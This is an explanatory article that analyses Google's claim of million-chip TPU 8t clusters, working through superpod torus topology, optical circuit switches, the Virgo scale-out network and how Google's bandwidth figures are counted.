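# Google's claim of million-chip clusters with its eighth-generation TPUs

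## What did Google say, and what does a million-chip cluster mean?

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. It is a kind of accelerator, a chip that is less flexible than an ordinary processor but faster at one type of calculation. For AI, that calculation is mostly multiplying large matrices. According to Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, a TPU does this by passing numbers through a grid of thousands of arithmetic units, so it seldom has to access memory. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used accelerators. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and rents the chips to customers through its cloud business.

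On 22 April 2026, at its Google Cloud Next conference, Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference (running a finished model). It also said that about a million TPU 8t chips could work as one cluster. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* presented that figure in its headline as an advantage over Nvidia. Google's posts worded the claim differently, in ways that affect what it implies about where the chips are and how well they would work together.

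### Why a large training run needs a network

Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The largest models have too many parameters to fit on one chip. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory for the TPU 8t. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, so ten chips could just hold them. Training needs further memory for intermediate results.

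Time is the other constraint. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a trillion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^25 operations. The TPU 8t has a peak rate of 12.6 petaflops, or 12.6 × 10^15 operations per second, on 4-bit numbers (the format known as FP4). Running at that rate, one chip would need about 150 years, and 9,600 chips about six days. Real runs take much longer because chips do not sustain their peak rate and some parts of the calculation need more precise numbers than FP4. Google made the point about precision at the Hot Chips 2026 conference, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

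Chips that share a training run have to exchange data constantly. In data parallelism, the simplest way to divide the work, many copies of the model each process a different share of the data. After every step, the copies combine their updates through an all-reduce, which sums the values on all the chips and gives every chip the result. If a copy spans several chips, those chips also exchange partial results during each step. No copy can start the next step until the sum arrives, so one slow machine holds up the rest. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes the resulting traffic as synchronised, millisecond-scale bursts and warns that a single "straggler" can throttle a whole cluster.

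A cluster is a set of accelerators connected by links fast enough for them to share one job. With slow links, the same chips would still be useful for many small jobs, but they would be idle for much of a large training run.

Google builds the links at three levels:

- **Scale-up** networking joins chips within a pod. For TPUs this is the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), which runs directly from chip to chip. The largest group of TPU 8t chips that it joins is the superpod.
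- **Scale-out** networking joins pods within a data centre. Google introduced a dedicated network for this, Virgo Network, together with TPU 8t. Earlier TPUs used the company's general data-centre network, as ServeTheHome reported.
- **Scale-across** networking joins data centres with one another. Siman-Tov and Singh assign this traffic to Jupiter, Google's general data-centre network, which also connects the chips to storage.

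Bandwidth drops sharply outside the pod. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) reports that each TPU 8t can exchange 19.2 terabits per second over the scale-up links but 400 gigabits per second over the scale-out network. This 48-to-1 ratio gives programmers a strong reason to keep the heaviest exchanges inside a pod. Google's April posts contain no comparable per-chip figure for the links between sites.

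### How Google worded the claim

Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, makes the most ambitious version of the claim in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. He credits Virgo, JAX and Pathways with "near-linear scaling for up to a million chips in a single logical cluster". JAX is a programming library, and Pathways is Google's system for running one program across many pods. Near-linear scaling means that total useful speed grows almost in proportion to the number of chips. Vahdat doesn't give a percentage, but at 90% of the ideal, for example, a million chips would do the work of 900,000 perfectly efficient ones.

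A "logical" cluster is one that software presents to the programmer as a single machine. The term doesn't specify where the hardware is, so the million chips need not be in one place.

Vahdat and Mark Lohmeyer, who manages Google's AI computing business, gave two more versions of the claim in a post that day, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026). In the passage on the new chips, they promise to turn months of training into weeks with "1 million+ TPU chips in a single cluster". This version omits "logical" and replaces "up to" with a plus sign, so a million is no longer the maximum. In the passage on networking, they write that Google can connect 134,000 TPUs in a single data centre, and more than a million "across multiple data center sites". The million-chip cluster is therefore a group of data centres that work on one job.

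In their technical post, Gupta and Mugazambi use "cluster" in two senses within two sentences. They write that Google scales training "beyond a single cluster", and then that JAX and Pathways make it possible to reach more than a million chips "in a single training cluster". The passage makes sense if the first "cluster" is a physical installation with all its chips on one network, and the second is everything that one training job occupies. Enns (2026), in *What’s new with the Cross-Cloud Network at Next ‘26*, explains more plainly that one Virgo fabric (a network of switches that works as a unit) links up to 134,000 chips, and that improvements to Pathways and JAX connect several such fabrics to pass a million.

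ITPro pointed out that a 134,000-chip fabric inside one data centre is useful to organisations whose sensitive training data has to stay in a particular place. A larger cluster spread over several sites may not suit them.

The posts also differ on the cluster size for which they promise near-linear scaling. Vahdat promises it for a million chips, while Gupta and Mugazambi promise it for the single fabric of 134,000. The larger claim is harder to meet because a cluster that spans several sites has to send part of its traffic over longer links, so a good result inside one data centre would not establish it. None of the April posts includes a measured scaling curve for either size.

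In the keynote, Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, described Virgo as joining TPU 8t superpods, or Nvidia systems, into supercomputers with "hundreds of thousands of accelerators" (Kurian, 2026, *Welcome to Google Cloud Next '26*). Taken literally, that figure is higher than the number of chips one data centre's fabric connects, but well short of a million.

Google has since repeated the claim and explained why it relies on several sites. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, restated the million-chip figure on 26 May, again using the phrases "near-linear scaling" and "a single logical cluster". They argue that data is much easier to move than electricity, so Google places data centres where it can get power and uses optical fibre to pool their computing capacity. Siman-Tov and Singh had already written in April that training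 demands exceed the power and space of a single data centre. Lin (2026), in *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips*, reported that at the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in September, Google again described a system spanning several data centres, and power again came up as the constraint.

The posts are less clear about which network carries traffic between data centres. Siman-Tov and Singh say Jupiter does. Koley and Singh write that Virgo "can expand across multiple data centers", while Jupiter provides access to the wide-area network, the long-distance links between Google's locations. Both statements could be true if Virgo reaches neighbouring buildings and Jupiter handles traffic to more distant sites, but Google does not say so in these posts.

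### From one chip to a million

The table lists the sizes Google gives for TPU 8t and the network that makes each one possible. The superpod counts in the last two rows and the peak rate in the last row are calculated from Google's figures.

| Level | Chips | Superpods | What joins the chips | Peak FP4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | – | – | 12.6 petaflops |
| Superpod | 9,600 | 1 | ICI (scale-up) | 121 exaflops |
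| One data centre | about 134,000 | about 14 | Virgo Network (scale-out) | about 1,700 exaflops |
| Several sites | more than 1 million | about 104 | Jupiter and wide-area links (scale-across), with Pathways and JAX coordinating the work | about 12,600 exaflops |

An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, or 10^18 operations per second. Fourteen superpods contain 134,400 chips, which is presumably where the 134,000 figure comes from. A million chips would fill about 7.4 fabrics of that size, so a million-chip cluster built this way needs at least eight. Gupta and Mugazambi also describe TPU 8t as a design for "hundreds of superpods". Two hundred superpods would contain 1.92 million chips, so either the phrase is imprecise or the design allows for many more chips than the advertised million.

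Each cluster's peak rate is the peak rate of one chip multiplied by the number of chips. At 12.6 petaflops per chip, 9,600 chips give 121 exaflops and 134,000 chips give about 1,700 exaflops, which match Google's published totals. The totals therefore do not account for the time that chips spend waiting for data, for one another or for repairs, so a cluster that scaled badly would have the same peak rate as one that scaled well.

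The two largest sizes also depend on Google's networks at least as much as on the TPU. Vahdat and Lohmeyer give similar limits for Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs on Virgo, of up to 80,000 in one data centre and up to 960,000 across several sites.

### What "a million chips" can refer to

Google's April figure is a supported maximum, the largest cluster that the company says its hardware and software allow. Google writes in the posts that it "can" connect a million chips and that TPU 8t "can" provide near-linear scaling for them, which fits this reading. Because the figure describes a design, it can be accurate before Google has installed a cluster that large.

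A cluster is built once its chips, power, cooling and network connections are all in place and working. A superpod takes up 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome, so a million chips would need more than 31,000 racks.

Even a finished cluster of that size might run thousands of separate jobs and never a single training run on all million chips. Operators commonly divide large installations among many users and jobs. Google itself rents out "slices", which Google Cloud defines as smaller, dedicated portions of a pod. The near-linear claim concerns the much harder case, in which one job uses all the chips at once and they have to stay synchronized.

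Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to use as many as one million TPUs, according to Overclock3D's *Google deploys its 7th Generation “Ironwood” TPU, and it bests Nvidia Blackwell*, which covers the previous generation of the chip. This order is easy to confuse with Google's April claim because the numbers match. But an order only fixes how many chips a customer may use. The customer could spread them over unconnected sites, or use many of them to answer queries and never to train a model. The order is therefore evidence of demand, but little evidence of the size of the largest cluster.

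None of Google's posts of 22 April reports a completed training run on a million chips or identifies a cluster of that size in operation. Vahdat wrote at the time that both new chips would become generally available "later this year". On 9 November Google added two more systems to the eighth generation, and Vahdat (2026) wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs had nearly 100 customers. The product page that month still advertised "1 million+ TPUs in a single logical training cluster" and marked TPU 8t "Coming soon". That label refers to what cloud customers can rent, so it doesn't show how many of the chips Google already runs for itself.

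## How are 9,600 chips joined into one superpod?

The superpod's design goes back to TPU v4, which Google deployed in 2020. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) explain in *TPU v4* that Google usually publishes detailed papers on a chip only after running it for some time. Much of what outsiders know about how the chips are joined therefore comes from TPU v4 and from Ironwood, the seventh generation.

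### The chip and its links

Each TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of memory, in stacks beside the processor. Gupta and Mugazambi put the memory's speed at 6,528 gigabytes per second. Across 9,600 chips, the memory adds up to about 2.07 petabytes.

Vahdat describes the superpod's 121 exaflops as nearly three times an Ironwood pod's computing performance, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers (FP4), while Ironwood's 42.5 exaflops are for 8-bit numbers (FP8). XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* points out that Ironwood runs 4-bit operations no faster than 8-bit ones, that training uses FP4 less often than inference does, and that Google withheld TPU 8t's speed in other formats. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix unit. If the FP8 rate is half the FP4 rate, a superpod reaches about 60 exaflops in FP8, or 1.4 times Ironwood's figure. The superpod has only 4% more chips than Ironwood's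 9,216, and each chip's memory is about 12% slower than Ironwood's. According to ServeTheHome, Google argued at Hot Chips that inference needs more memory bandwidth per unit of computation than training does.

The 19.2 terabits per second that ITPro reported for each chip's ICI links is consistent with Google's own statements. Vahdat's announcement gives that figure for TPU 8i and says only that TPU 8t doubles the bandwidth of the older chip, Ironwood. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 1,200 gigabytes per second for Ironwood, or 9.6 terabits, which doubles to 19.2. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* also gives 19.2 terabits per second for TPU 8t. This equals 2,400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Divided across six links, it allows 200 gigabytes per second each way on each link, so a chip can send at most 1,200 gigabytes per second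 and receive the same amount.

### What "shared" memory means

Vahdat calls the two petabytes "a single, massive pool of memory". Physically, the pool is 9,600 separate memories, one beside each processor. In *Ironwood*, a presentation on the previous generation, Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) describe the shared memory as "directly addressable" and "non-coherent". The first term means that a chip can refer to a location in another chip's memory by its address. The second means that software, rather than hardware, has to make sure no processor goes on using an old copy of a value after another processor has changed it. Training suits such a system fairly well, because the TPU compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip) decides in advance when the chips will exchange data.

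A chip also can't reach all of the pool's memory at the same speed. A TPU 8t reads its own memory at 6,528 gigabytes per second, more than five times as fast as it can receive data over all six of its links combined. Data from a distant chip also has to pass through other chips, taking up capacity on their links. Programmers and compilers therefore still have to decide which chip holds which part of a model. The pool does let chips fetch small pieces of data directly from one another. In TPU v4, Google used this for recommendation models, whose lookup tables are too large for one chip.

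### The three-dimensional torus

The chips in a superpod form a 3D torus. The simplest torus is a ring. If 20 chips are in a row, each linked to its neighbours, a message from one end to the other takes 19 hops. Linking the two ends turns the row into a ring, so messages can take the shorter way round and none takes more than 10 hops.

A 3D torus does the same along three axes. Each chip has a position (x, y, z) and belongs to three rings, one in each direction. It has two neighbours on each ring, so six in all. Wrap-around links close the rings by connecting chips on opposite faces of the grid. According to Jouppi and colleagues, every TPU since 2017 has contained a router that passes on messages for other chips, so the torus needs no separate switches to read and forward them.

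When all three sides are even numbers, the longest path is half of each side added up:

longest path = X/2 + Y/2 + Z/2

Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest path between 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. They do not give the shape of a full superpod. Its 9,600 chips could, for example, be arranged as 20 × 20 × 24, with a longest path of 10 + 10 + 12 = 32 hops and an average path of about 16. Without the wrap-around links, the longest path would be 61 hops. This is the most compact arrangement that satisfies Google Cloud's rule for large Ironwood slices, which requires every side to be a multiple of four.

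| Shape | Chips | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 6 hops |
| 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 | 12 hops |
| 4 × 4 × 32 | 512 | 20 hops |
| 8 × 8 × 16 | 1,024 | 16 hops |
| 20 × 20 × 24 (illustrative) | 9,600 | 32 hops |

Perhaps no single torus spans the whole superpod. A pod of TPU v5p, an older training chip, had 8,960 chips, but the largest shape Google Cloud lists for it is 16 × 16 × 24, or 6,144 chips. Google Cloud lists shapes for Ironwood up to the full pod of 9,216 chips.

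### Which traffic suits a torus

The torus suits the all-reduce, which combines the updates after each training step. Suppose 20 chips in a ring each hold a long list of numbers, and all of them need the sum of the 20 lists. Each chip divides its list into 20 pieces. In the first step, every chip sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers for that piece. In the second step, every chip passes on the partial sum it has just made. After 19 steps, each chip holds the finished sum of one piece. The finished pieces then travel round the ring for 19 more steps, until every chip has all of them.

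Every chip sends data at every step of this procedure, and each message travels only one hop. In total, each chip sends slightly less than twice the amount of data in its list, however many chips the ring contains.

The drawback of a long ring is that it takes many steps, 19,198 for a single ring through all 9,600 chips. In a torus, the chips can instead sum along the first axis, then the second, then the third, handling a smaller share of the data each time. They then pass the results back along the axes in reverse order. In the 20 × 20 × 24 example, this takes 2 × (19 + 19 + 23) = 122 steps, and each chip still sends less than twice the amount of data in its list.

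The three axes also match common ways of dividing a training job. StorageReview says frontier jobs typically put data parallelism on one axis, tensor parallelism (splitting single matrix operations between chips) on another, and pipeline parallelism (giving successive layers of the model to different chips) on the third. The traffic from each kind of parallelism then mostly has its own links.

An all-to-all exchange, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip, is harder because most messages have to cross many links. Mixture-of-experts models produce this pattern. Some of their layers consist of many separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. When the experts are on different chips, the tokens have to travel to those chips and the results have to travel back.

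An all-to-all exchange is limited by the network's bisection bandwidth, the data rate it can carry between two equal halves of its machines. Cutting the 20 × 20 × 24 torus across the middle of its long side cuts 400 rings in two places each, and those 800 links can carry 160,000 gigabytes per second each way. On average, half of what each chip sends has to cross the cut, so the 4,800 chips on one side could send at most about 67 gigabytes per second each, one-eighteenth of the 1,200 that each chip can put on its links. The torus shape is illustrative, and real traffic would stay below this theoretical ceiling.

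The ceiling is higher in a smaller torus, at 200 gigabytes per second per chip for 8 × 8 × 8 chips with the same links. Jouppi and colleagues explain that the bisection bandwidth of a 3D torus grows in proportion to N^(2/3) for N chips. A torus with eight times as many chips therefore has half as much bisection bandwidth per chip. Programmers thus have a reason to keep a model's experts close together and to use the rest of the superpod for more copies of the model, which need to exchange only sums.

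Google has other ways to reduce the problem. TPU v4 offered a "twisted" torus, in which some wrap-around links lead to a different row from the one they started in. This shortens the longest paths without adding hardware. Jouppi and colleagues measured a 1.63-fold increase in all-to-all throughput from twisting on 128 chips and a 1.31-fold increase on 256. TPU 8t also has SparseCores, small processors for irregular data movement. StorageReview says they can sort and rearrange tokens on their way to the experts.

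Software can also avoid the all-to-all pattern. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes software that runs mixture-of-experts models on Ironwood in three steps. It gives every chip in a group all of the group's tokens, runs the experts, then adds up the results while distributing them. The exchanges in the first and last steps suit a ring, but chips also receive tokens that their own experts don't need. The paper studied inference on small groups of chips, so its results provide little evidence about the method's overhead in a training run on thousands.

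### How mirrors join the blocks

In TPU v4 and Ironwood, Google builds the torus from blocks of 4 × 4 × 4 chips rather than wiring it as one fixed grid. Each block's 64 chips and their host computers fit in one rack. Copper cables and circuit boards link the chips inside a block, and optical fibres link the blocks. Optical links cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones, according to Jouppi and colleagues, but they reach much further.

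A block has six faces with 16 chips on each, so 96 optical links lead out of it, all to optical circuit switches (OCSs). Inside an OCS, tiny movable mirrors direct the light from one fibre into another, like a plugboard that software can rearrange in milliseconds. An OCS does not turn the light into electrical signals or read the address on each packet of data, as an ordinary network switch does. Because the mirrors reflect whatever light arrives, they do not limit the data rate of a link.

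In TPU v4, the two links at matching positions on opposite faces of a block go to the same optical circuit switch. A block's 96 links therefore go to 48 switches, two to each. Each switch has 128 working ports, enough for 64 blocks of 64 chips, or 4,096 chips in total. Ironwood uses the same pattern with larger switches. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) calculate in *TPUv7* that its 144 blocks need 48 switches with 288 ports each.

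The same pattern with 150 blocks would give TPU 8t's 9,600 chips, and each of the 48 switches would need 300 ports. But Google has not confirmed that it kept the 64-chip block, and the racks have changed. With 300 racks per superpod, each rack holds 32 chips, so a 64-chip block would now fill two racks.

When a single block runs as its own torus, the fourth chip in each row along the z axis links to an OCS, whose mirrors send the light back to the first chip, closing a ring of four. To make a 4 × 4 × 8 torus from two blocks, the switches redirect the light so that the fourth chip of the first block connects to the first chip of the second, and the fourth chip of the second block connects back to the first chip of the first. Each pair of four-chip rings becomes one ring of eight. This requires new mirror positions in 16 switches but no recabling.

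According to Patel and colleagues, a chip on one face of a block can connect only to the chip at the matching position on the opposite face of a block. Any block can still connect to any other, even one far away in the data centre. With TPU v3, which had fixed wiring, a job for 256 chips had to wait for 256 adjacent chips to become free, whereas with TPU v4 it could run on any four free blocks. Google could also use each TPU v4 rack as soon as it was installed, while a TPU v3 system was unusable until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place.

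The switches can also give slices of the same size different shapes. Jouppi and colleagues tested this on 512 TPU v4 chips. Changing a novice's layout for a language model from 4 × 8 × 16 to 8 × 8 × 8 made training 2.3 times as fast, and changing an expert's layout for GPT-3 from 8 × 8 × 8 to 4 × 8 × 16 made it 1.2 times as fast. The best shape differed between the two cases, so a fixed torus would have slowed one of them. But the tests also changed how the model was divided between the chips, so the shape alone does not account for the whole gain.

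Jouppi and colleagues report that the switches, fibres and other optical parts account for less than 5% of TPU v4's cost and less than 3% of its power. The mirrors normally keep their positions throughout a job, while the routers on the chips handle individual messages.

### Replacing a faulty block

The switches also let Google replace broken hardware without rewiring. Google said at Hot Chips, as ServeTheHome reported, that when a TPU 8t is faulty, the system drops the chip, assigns a spare and restores the job from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state). 张's *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, a Chinese-language account of an interview with Vahdat, reports that the mirrors can redirect light to a spare rack within milliseconds. The job loses more time than that because it has to load the checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved. A broken link is less serious. Vahdat wrote in April that TPU 8t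 can detect faulty ICI links and route around them without interrupting the job.

Replacing chips requires spares, and a job that uses all 9,600 chips leaves none in its superpod. Jouppi and colleagues found it much easier in practice to schedule 3,072 of TPU v4's 4,096 chips than all of them. In their sample of one day's use in November 2022, the largest slice size that made up at least 0.1% of the total was 3,072 chips. Patel and colleagues likewise expected customers to rarely use all 9,216 chips of an Ironwood pod as one slice, because larger slices are more prone to failures. If Google holds back spares in the same way for TPU 8t, a million working chips will require more than the roughly 104 superpods calculated by dividing a million by 9,600.

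### Why TPU 8i has a different layout

TPU 8i, the inference chip, uses a layout called Boardfly. Four chips form a board, eight fully connected boards form a group, and optical circuit switches connect 36 groups into a pod of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. A message between any two active chips takes at most seven hops, compared with 16 in the 8 × 8 × 16 torus. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so delays between chips add up. Vahdat told ITPro that Google's earlier layout favoured throughput over latency (the delay before data arrives). Training moves much more data at each step, mostly in exchanges that suit rings, so TPU 8t keeps the torus. Each chip can do the other's work, but less efficiently. Google's claim of near-linear scaling to a million chips is about TPU 8t.

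## How does the Virgo Network join 134,000 chips in one data centre?

A job that needs more than 9,600 TPU 8t chips must send some of its traffic outside the torus, through network switches. In earlier generations that traffic went over Jupiter, the network that also serves the rest of the data centre. Virgo mainly changes how fast each chip can reach chips in other superpods. The 134,000 figure is not the most TPUs Google has said it can connect, since Google Cloud advertised Ironwood clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips on Jupiter.

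### Why the general network became a limit

Google designed Jupiter for many unrelated programs. *Speed, scale and reliability* (Vahdat, 2024) describes a network in which a job can run anywhere among more than 100,000 servers, alongside many other services. Unrelated programs rarely all send data at once, so their peaks largely average out. Network designers therefore often use oversubscription, giving the upper layers of a network less capacity than the machines below could use if they all sent at once. As StorageReview explains, this works well when most traffic runs between users and servers. In training, nearly all the traffic runs between chips, and a shortage of capacity in any layer makes every step longer.

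*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a three-layer network that Meta built with an oversubscription ratio of 2.8 to 1 between zones of the cluster. If every GPU sent data to another zone at once, each would get about 36% of its normal rate. Meta's earlier network for Llama 3 had a ratio of 7 to 1, which would leave each GPU about 14%.

Training traffic comes in synchronised bursts, which makes the problem worse. A link that runs at full speed for 10 milliseconds in every second is 1% busy on average, but it has no spare capacity during those 10 milliseconds. Koley and Singh note that conventional monitoring, which samples a network every 30 seconds, usually misses such bursts.

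When two streams of 400 gigabits per second arrive at a switch and both have to leave through the same 400-gigabit port, 50 megabytes of surplus data build up every millisecond. The switch holds that data in its buffer, a small memory for waiting traffic, and once the buffer is full it must drop data or make the senders slow down. Either way, some chip receives its data late and becomes a straggler that the rest of the job waits for, even when every chip is healthy.

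Meanwhile, each chip needed more bandwidth. Google Cloud lists 50 gigabits per second of data-centre bandwidth for each TPU v5p and 100 for each Ironwood chip. For TPU 8t, ITPro and XPU.pub both report 400. According to Vahdat, the largest Jupiter fabric in 2024 could carry 13.1 petabits (13.1 million gigabits) per second. At Ironwood's rate, 134,400 chips would need 13.4 petabits per second, slightly more than that fabric could carry. At TPU 8t's rate, they would need 53.8 petabits per second, about four times its capacity.

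Vahdat wrote in April that Google derived Virgo's bandwidth targets from the needs of trillion-parameter training. Suppose, for example, that each of 14 superpods trains its own copy of a trillion-parameter model, and that the updates take up two bytes per parameter, or 2,000 gigabytes in total. Each superpod first sums its own updates over ICI, so that each chip holds the finished sum for one 9,600th of the model, about 208 megabytes. Each chip then combines its share with those of its 13 counterparts in the other superpods, using the ring procedure described earlier, and sends about 387 megabytes. This takes at least 31 milliseconds at 100 gigabits per second, and about 8 at 400. Software can hide some of that time by starting the exchange before the calculation ends, but all 134,400 chips still send at once.

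### What happens to a message on Virgo

Virgo carries only the traffic between accelerators. Storage and general computing traffic stays on the Jupiter network, so a surge of file transfers does not compete with a training step. Siman-Tov and Singh say that Google can now upgrade either network without disturbing the other.

When a TPU 8t chip sends a message to another superpod, a network card reads the data directly from the chip's memory, a technique called remote direct memory access. In earlier generations, according to StorageReview, the data first went into the host computer's memory, and a separate operation then moved it on. The network card passes the message to a switch in Virgo's lower layer, which sends it up to a switch in the upper layer. That switch sends it down to the lower-layer switch nearest its destination, and a second network card writes it into the receiving chip's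 memory. The message crosses three switches, compared with up to five in a three-layer network.

Google calls this layout "flat" because it has few layers, but a job on several superpods still runs on two different networks, with much faster links inside the torus than outside it. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an advantage of the pod that programmers have only one tier of network to deal with. Programmers lose that advantage when a job needs more than one superpod.

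### How many ports the switches need

Fourteen superpods contain 134,400 chips and fill 4,200 racks. The number of ports on each switch, called its radix, determines whether two layers of switches can connect them all.

Suppose every switch has R ports. A lower-layer switch uses half of them to connect to chips and the other half to connect to R/2 upper-layer switches, with one link to each. Its capacity upwards then equals its capacity downwards, so the chips below can all send at full speed without overfilling the links above. Engineers call such a network non-blocking. An upper-layer switch uses its R ports to connect to R lower-layer switches. The total number of chips is therefore:

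chips = R × R/2 = R²/2

*Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) describes a small network of this type, in which 64 lower switches and 32 upper ones serve 2,048 GPUs. That number equals R²/2, where R is the number of ports on each switch, in this case 64. For 134,400 chips, R has to be at least √268,800, or about 519.

That is a lot of ports at the speed a TPU 8t needs, because a switch's ports share a fixed total capacity. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) uses switches of 51.2 terabits per second in its examples. Such a switch has 128 ports of 400 gigabits per second, and two layers of them connect 128²/2 = 8,192 chips, fewer than one superpod contains.

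### How planes solve the problem

Virgo avoids this limit by using planes, which are separate networks that run side by side. Every plane connects to every chip, and each chip divides its bandwidth among the planes. If a chip splits 400 gigabits per second over four planes, its connection to each plane carries only 100, so the same 51.2-terabit switch can have 512 ports instead of 128. The number of chips each plane can connect grows with the square of the number of ports per switch, so four times as many ports connect 16 times as many chips.

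The table shows how many chips two layers of switches can connect, for two switch capacities. Google has not said which switches Virgo uses, so both capacities are examples.

| Planes | Speed per chip on each plane | Chips reached with 51.2 Tb/s switches | Chips reached with 102.4 Tb/s switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 Gb/s | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 200 Gb/s | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 100 Gb/s | 131,072 | 524,288 |

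Four planes of the smaller switch can connect 131,072 chips, just short of Google's 134,000. That is enough for 13 complete superpods and part of a fourteenth. With the larger switch, four planes could connect far more chips than Google advertises. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* gives the same total of 131,072 for GPUs with 800 gigabits per second each, split across eight planes of 100 gigabits per second.

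Planes save a layer of switches but don't add bandwidth, since each chip has the same 400 gigabits per second however it divides them. With two layers, each chip's share of a plane uses three switch ports: one facing the chip and one at each end of the link between the layers. With three layers, it uses five. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* likewise estimates that a two-layer design needs three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer one, and two-thirds as many optical parts.

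Planes also limit the damage from a fault. Koley and Singh write that each of Virgo's planes has its own control domain, so a control fault in one plane need not spread to the others. With four planes, a chip that lost contact with one would still have three-quarters of its bandwidth.

In return, the network has to distribute traffic much more carefully. In a design with four planes of 512-port switches, a chip can reach a distant chip by 1,024 routes, one through each of the 256 upper switches on each plane. If two streams take the same link, each slows down while other links sit idle. Non-blocking wiring provides enough routes for every chip to send at full speed to a different partner, but it doesn't ensure that traffic uses them evenly. It also doesn't help when many chips send to the same one, because the last link to that chip limits their combined speed.

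*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), which describes Nvidia's Ethernet network, recommends the same general approach as Google's, using shallow networks with several planes and many ports per switch. The recommendation is based on experience with several large training clusters. Methods that relied on software or the host computers reacted too slowly for synchronised training, so Nvidia's network controls traffic in hardware.

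### How much of the design Google has disclosed

Google's posts describe Virgo as a dedicated network of switches with many ports, arranged in two non-blocking layers, with several planes under separate control. According to ServeTheHome, Google repeated the figures of two layers, 134,000 TPUs and 47 petabits per second at Hot Chips 2026. Neither the posts nor ServeTheHome's account of the talk gives the number of ports per switch, the capacity of the switches or the number of planes.

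*Google unveils TPUv8t and Virgo network architecture*, the news aggregator PulseAugur's copy of a thread by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives the exact total of 134,400 chips in 14 pods. SemiAnalysis says that every lower switch in a plane connects to every upper switch, that optical modules in both layers split their capacity into links of 100 gigabits per second, and that Google doubles some of the links between the layers to keep the network non-blocking.

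Links of that speed would suit four planes, with one link from each chip to each plane. This is an inference from an analyst's description, and Google has not confirmed it. With doubled links, Virgo's switches would need more than the minimum of 519 ports, because a second link between the same two switches takes up ports without connecting more chips.

StorageReview adds that optical circuit switches also handle traffic between pods on Virgo. Siman-Tov and Singh don't mention these switches in their description of the network.

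### What 47 petabits per second means

Google says Virgo has a bisection bandwidth of up to 47 petabits per second. Divided among 134,400 chips, that is about 350 gigabits per second each, somewhat less than the reported 400. This division may not be valid, depending on how Google counts bisection bandwidth.

Cutting the network in half leaves 67,200 chips on each side. If every chip on one side sends 400 gigabits per second across the cut, the total is 26.9 petabits per second. The other side can send as much back at the same time, which brings the total for both directions to 53.8 petabits per second. Engineers use both the one-way and two-way figures. Google's figure of 47 petabits per second almost certainly counts both directions, because otherwise each chip would have to send 700 gigabits per second.

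Google counted Jupiter's capacity in a similar way. Vahdat multiplied 64 blocks by 204.8 terabits per second each to get 13.1 petabits per second. If that network were cut in half, the 32 blocks on each side could send at most 6.6 petabits per second in each direction.

Even with both directions included, Virgo's figure is about an eighth lower than the 53.8 petabits that 400 gigabits per chip would imply. Google may hold some capacity in reserve or subtract overheads, but it has not explained the difference. If the fabric can carry only 350 gigabits per second for each chip, it is oversubscribed by about 1.14 to 1 when all the chips send at 400. It would then be not quite "non-blocking", but far less oversubscribed than Meta's network, where the ratio is 2.8 to 1.

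Jouppi and other Google TPU engineers count bandwidth in one direction only, and note that some other companies would report double. They give an Ironwood pod's bisection bandwidth as 76,800 gigabytes per second, or 0.61 petabits per second. Counted the same way, Virgo's is 23.5 petabits per second, half the advertised figure.

The same problem affects the 48-to-1 ratio between the speeds of a TPU 8t's fast and slow links, which comes from ITPro's figures. The ICI figure includes both directions, while the scale-out figure includes only one, as is usual for Ethernet. If both are measured in one direction, the ratio is 24 to 1.

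That advantage applies when chips exchange data with their neighbours in the torus. The 20 × 20 × 24 arrangement in the example above can carry about 33 gigabytes per second for each sending chip between the two halves of a superpod, while Virgo can carry about 44 between its own two halves. The switches outside the superpod may therefore offer each chip about as much capacity as the torus inside it for traffic that goes evenly in all directions.

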